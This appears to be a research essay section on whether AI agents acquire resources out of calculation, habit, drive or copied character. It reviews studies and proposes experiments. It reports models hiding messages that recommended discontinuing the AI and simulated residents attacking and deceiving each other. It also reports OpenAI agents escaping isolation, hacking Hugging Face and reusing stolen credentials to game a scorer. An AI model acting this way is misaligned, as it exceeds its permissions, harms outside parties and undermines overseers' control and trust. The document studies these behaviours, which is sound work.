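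### Do agents want what is useful?

If agents take resources because they have calculated the benefit, they should ask for what would help most. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) tested this by asking coding models, at various points in their work, which single extra resource they wanted. Qwen3-14B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for feedback from running their code 95–100% of the time, although it was the least valuable option.

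On tasks that involved writing a single function, these three models' choices achieved only 10–27% of the improvement possible with the best choice each time, less than random choices would have achieved. GPT-5.6 was more flexible and asked for information 49% of the time on these tasks, but on larger codebases it chose feedback 71% of the time.

A model that makes the same request almost every time, whatever the problem, is probably not working out what would help each time. A wrong request alone would not show this, because an agent that does work it out can still make mistakes. Habit is a plausible explanation, since coding models run a lot of code in training, but the study did not compare models with different training. The study also could not show whether models tend to take more than they need, because each model could ask for only one thing.

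A much larger study, *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), varied how useful misconduct itself was. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces, some based on Anthropic's blackmail test. The models had opportunities for "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the AI. The researchers varied 12 features of the workplaces independently and collected 628,653 responses.

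They classed six of the features as strategic, because a calculating agent should care about them. These included whether the AI had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with people's, and whether the misconduct would work. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant material, and instructions to act independently or avoid misconduct. The researchers then estimated the effect of each feature with this model:

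P(unsanctioned) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂))

The number b reflects how often a given model misbehaves in a given workplace, and each c is the contribution of one feature. Adding 0.69 to the sum doubles the odds of misconduct, so a model that misbehaves 5% of the time would instead misbehave about 9.5% of the time.

Strategic and non-strategic features explained behaviour about equally well, and strategic features did not clearly matter more in more capable models. A stated goal, a conflict over goals, and instructions about independence or misconduct had the largest effects. Whether the misconduct would achieve anything had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models respond more to the striking parts of a story than to the consequences of their actions.

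That favours copying or habit over calculation, but only slightly. The scenarios often discussed a conflict over several paragraphs but indicated more subtly whether an action would work, so some models may not have noticed. The researchers did not systematically check what the models believed, and an agent that hides a message because it wrongly thinks this will work is still acting for a reason.

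In one of the workplaces, a user asked the AI to send an urgent email opposing a decision about buying GPUs, the specialised processors that AI systems run on. Failing to send it counted as unsanctioned behaviour. Recent Claude models almost never failed when there was no conflict over goals, but failed much more often when there was one. In the transcripts, the models often asked the user for clarification first, and Järviniemi and colleagues think they may have been more careful because the disagreement was more serious. The failures are therefore not clear evidence that the models were protecting their supply of computing power.

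### How a test can produce its own result

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of these workplaces, so they had to change the scenarios until some appeared. This creates a risk of circular reasoning. Suppose researchers start with a scenario that threatens the AI, rewrite it until a model misbehaves, and then remove the threat. The misbehaviour will probably become less common, whatever caused it, because the researchers selected a version where it happened to be frequent. They might then wrongly conclude that the model wants to survive.

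To reduce this risk, they tried their changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of features. This makes the comparison between features fairer, but the scenarios are still unusually tempting, so the rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary work.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, recent Claude models most often mentioned this possibility unprompted. A conflict over goals raised the odds that they would mention it, at most about doubling them. So a feature of the scenario can change behaviour both by giving the model a motive and by making the situation look artificial. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might act as the scenario seems to call for.

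Reading a model's reasoning only partly shows whether it recognised a test, because it can do so without writing that down. Azarm and colleagues reviewed their transcripts for such remarks and made their computer as realistic as they could. But they also told the model, which was acting as a system administrator, that it would be terminated if its pass rate dropped below 70%. Real employers rarely say this, so it could have revealed the test.

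### Surplus and survival in a simulated town

To distinguish greed from need, researchers have to define how much is enough. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Human Values Matter*, using a simulated town of 25 residents, each played by a language model, usually GPT-4o. The residents start with seven to nine units of cash and need about one a day to stay alive. They earn more by working in one of three factories, where everyone shares the output equally. They can also give cash away or attack another resident to take all of theirs.

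GPT-5 read the records and labelled what the residents did. It counted an action as self-preservation if the main aim was to avoid an imminent danger such as starvation, and as power-seeking if the aim was control, influence or more resources than short-term survival required. Human reviewers checked 30 excerpts and found no errors.

The same attack could count as self-preservation or power-seeking, depending on why the resident made it. In one case that Zhang and colleagues present as self-preservation, the resident explains that it needs cash "to survive and increase my strength". The second half of that remark would fit the definition of power-seeking. A more objective measure would be the resident's cash on the day of the attack. A resident with one unit left is close to starving, while one with thirty could live for a month without working.

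Surplus cash also has a use in this town beyond paying for future days. If an attacker has a units and the target has b, the attack succeeds with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

With equal cash, an attack has a 50% chance of success. A two-unit lead raises this to 88%, and a six-unit lead to 99.8%. A failed attack costs the attacker no cash, though it may make an enemy. A calculating resident would therefore have good reason to accumulate more than it needs to eat, at least until it was far ahead of everyone else. Zhang and colleagues' categories separate surplus from survival but not useful surplus from useless surplus, so they don't distinguish a resident with a drive to accumulate from one that calculates how much is useful.

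The experiment is more informative about character because Zhang and colleagues gave the residents short descriptions of their values. These were based on ten values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz found across many cultures. Some residents, for example, read that they valued "power and control over resources, people, and outcomes". The records contained more betrayal and deception when more residents had this description (the correlation was 0.87 for both). Descriptions that rejected power had the opposite effect.

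This fits the prediction that a copied trait varies with the character being played, but the prompts make it almost inevitable. Zhang and colleagues told every resident that extra cash brings strength in fights, and ordered each one in capital letters to stay in character. The results show that GPT-4o can play someone who wants power, but not that it wants power when it hasn't been given that role. The researchers acknowledge that setting values by prompt produces temporary tendencies and can't establish what the underlying model is disposed to do.

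Wanting more than one needs was not purely destructive. Towns in which half the residents rejected power were also more prone to collapse than towns without assigned values. In the examples that Zhang and colleagues studied, residents enforced equality so strongly that they had little incentive to expand. Anyone who counts all surplus as a fault would overlook this effect.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

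While taking a test of hacking skills in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI later allowed two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to read roughly 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

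METR concluded that the agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, though the attack looks acquisitive because no task had called for access to another company's systems. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and were already confident that no legitimate solution existed. They went to Hugging Face to look for clues to how they could get a passing score anyway. Stealing answers seems to have been a less important motive.

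This fits instrumental calculation fairly well. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the software used in the test. When other agents looked for a connection and found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as an agent that valued access only as a means should. (Its record ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of time.)

The agents were also wrong about what they needed. They had already found a way to produce answers that would have passed, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI had not included that check, so the test required nothing they took from Hugging Face, although by their own understanding of the test they still didn't have enough. An agent can therefore take far more than it needs without wanting a surplus, and researchers who record only its actions won't be able to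 tell whether it wanted extra or misjudged what the task required.

The agents' pursuit of a high score could itself be a disposition learned in training. A reward-seeking model of the kind Redwood Research describes might treat another company's computers as a new means to its usual end. On this reading, the agents pursued the score so strongly because of their training, and sought access because they calculated that it would help them get that score.

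But many agents were not simply maximising their own scores. Some risked ruining their own attempts by running experiments to gather information for the group. Other agents recruited them, often choosing those that had little time left or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, so some had little to lose. METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help "peers". Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it.

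The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes an agent that went ahead because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another showed some restraint. It kept using the stolen access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks".

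People often go along with their peers, and the agents may have copied this from human writing. They may also have learned it in training, where OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. If agents that shared information scored higher, training would have strengthened the habit. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

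There is a little evidence of a broader interest in access. One agent found login details for a cloud computing service, noted that the others had not forbidden using them outside Hugging Face, and concluded that it was free to see what they gave access to. It might have been exploring for its own sake or looking for something useful to the group. METR only paraphrases the agent's reasoning and does not give enough detail to tell.

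METR's conclusions about motives depend mostly on what the agents wrote, and the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. They also had no access to the main model, an internal OpenAI model, so they couldn't run it again under different conditions. A simple experiment would have been to tell new copies exactly how the scorer worked and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face. If they didn't, the original agents had sought access as a means of learning about the scorer, and if they did, some other motive was at work.

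### Four experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Researchers could begin by giving an agent more processors than it needs. Suppose a job needs four processors, earns 1 point if finished, and has a 20% chance of crashing. Each spare processor the agent keeps halves that chance but deducts 0.01 points from its score. Before that deduction, the first spare adds 0.10 points to the expected score, the second 0.05, the third 0.025, the fourth 0.0125 and the fifth only about 0.006. An agent that maximizes its expected score would therefore keep four spares, for eight processors in total. If it started with forty, it would release 32.

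An agent that kept all forty processors would not necessarily have a drive. It might have overestimated the risk of a crash, so the researchers should ask for its estimate before it chooses. It might also have a habit of never releasing processors, perhaps because releasing them never mattered in training. Giving an agent more than it needs can rule out accurate calculation as the reason it keeps the surplus, but can't show whether the reason is a drive or a habit.

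The researchers could then make the resource worthless. They would tell an agent that has been saving its company's credits that the company had abolished them, and charge it a small fee in another currency to keep its balance. This reverses Robinson and Berridge's experiment, in which salt-starved rats suddenly wanted a lever they had avoided. A calculating agent should give up the credits at once. The highest fee an agent will pay to keep them would measure how strongly it holds on to them. Again, the researchers would have to check that the agent had understood the announcement, for instance by asking it what the credits could buy.

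Researchers could distinguish a drive from a narrow habit by replacing a familiar resource with a new one, such as "green permits" that can be exchanged for processor time and are explained only in the agent's instructions. A habit tied to the command for reserving processors would not extend to permits, whereas a drive or a calculation could. Once the agent had started collecting permits, the researchers would abolish them too. An agent that kept collecting them would show both retargeting and persistence after the original reason had gone. It would have to seek more permits, not just hold on to a few as the Brelands' raccoon did with its coins.

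Another group of agents should receive permits that are useless from the start. If these agents collect permits as readily as the others do, they may be collecting anything the instructions mention. Researchers would also have to avoid words such as "wealth" and "power", which suggest a role for the agents to act out.

A model copying a greedy character from human writing could pass all of these tests, because fictional misers also covet new things and keep worthless ones. The remaining experiment is to compare models trained on different text. Tice and colleagues have done this for models answering questions about short scenarios, but not for agents with real resources to take. One could train four models, one for each combination of two text collections and two sets of training tasks. Only one collection would contain many greedy characters, and only one set of tasks would reward taking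 spares. If how much the agents take depends mostly on the text, copying is the better explanation, whereas a trained habit or drive is more likely if it depends mostly on the tasks. If greedy text matters only when the tasks also reward taking spares, training may be selecting among copied characters.

Training four large models is expensive. A cheaper experiment would give one model different names and histories while keeping its job, permissions and instructions the same. This would show how much the character matters, but not where it came from. Experiments that train a disposition on purpose do show where it came from, but not whether ordinary training would produce it.

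None of these experiments requires a dramatic scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest studying more frequent, lower-stakes behaviour, even if it is more ambiguous, because there is more of it to compare. For example, every job provides a measurement of how many processors an agent reserves, whereas a search for blackmail or sabotage might find one case in a hundred. Companies could also collect these figures from agents doing real work, which a model is less likely to misidentify as a test, and compare them with what human engineers reserve for the same jobs.
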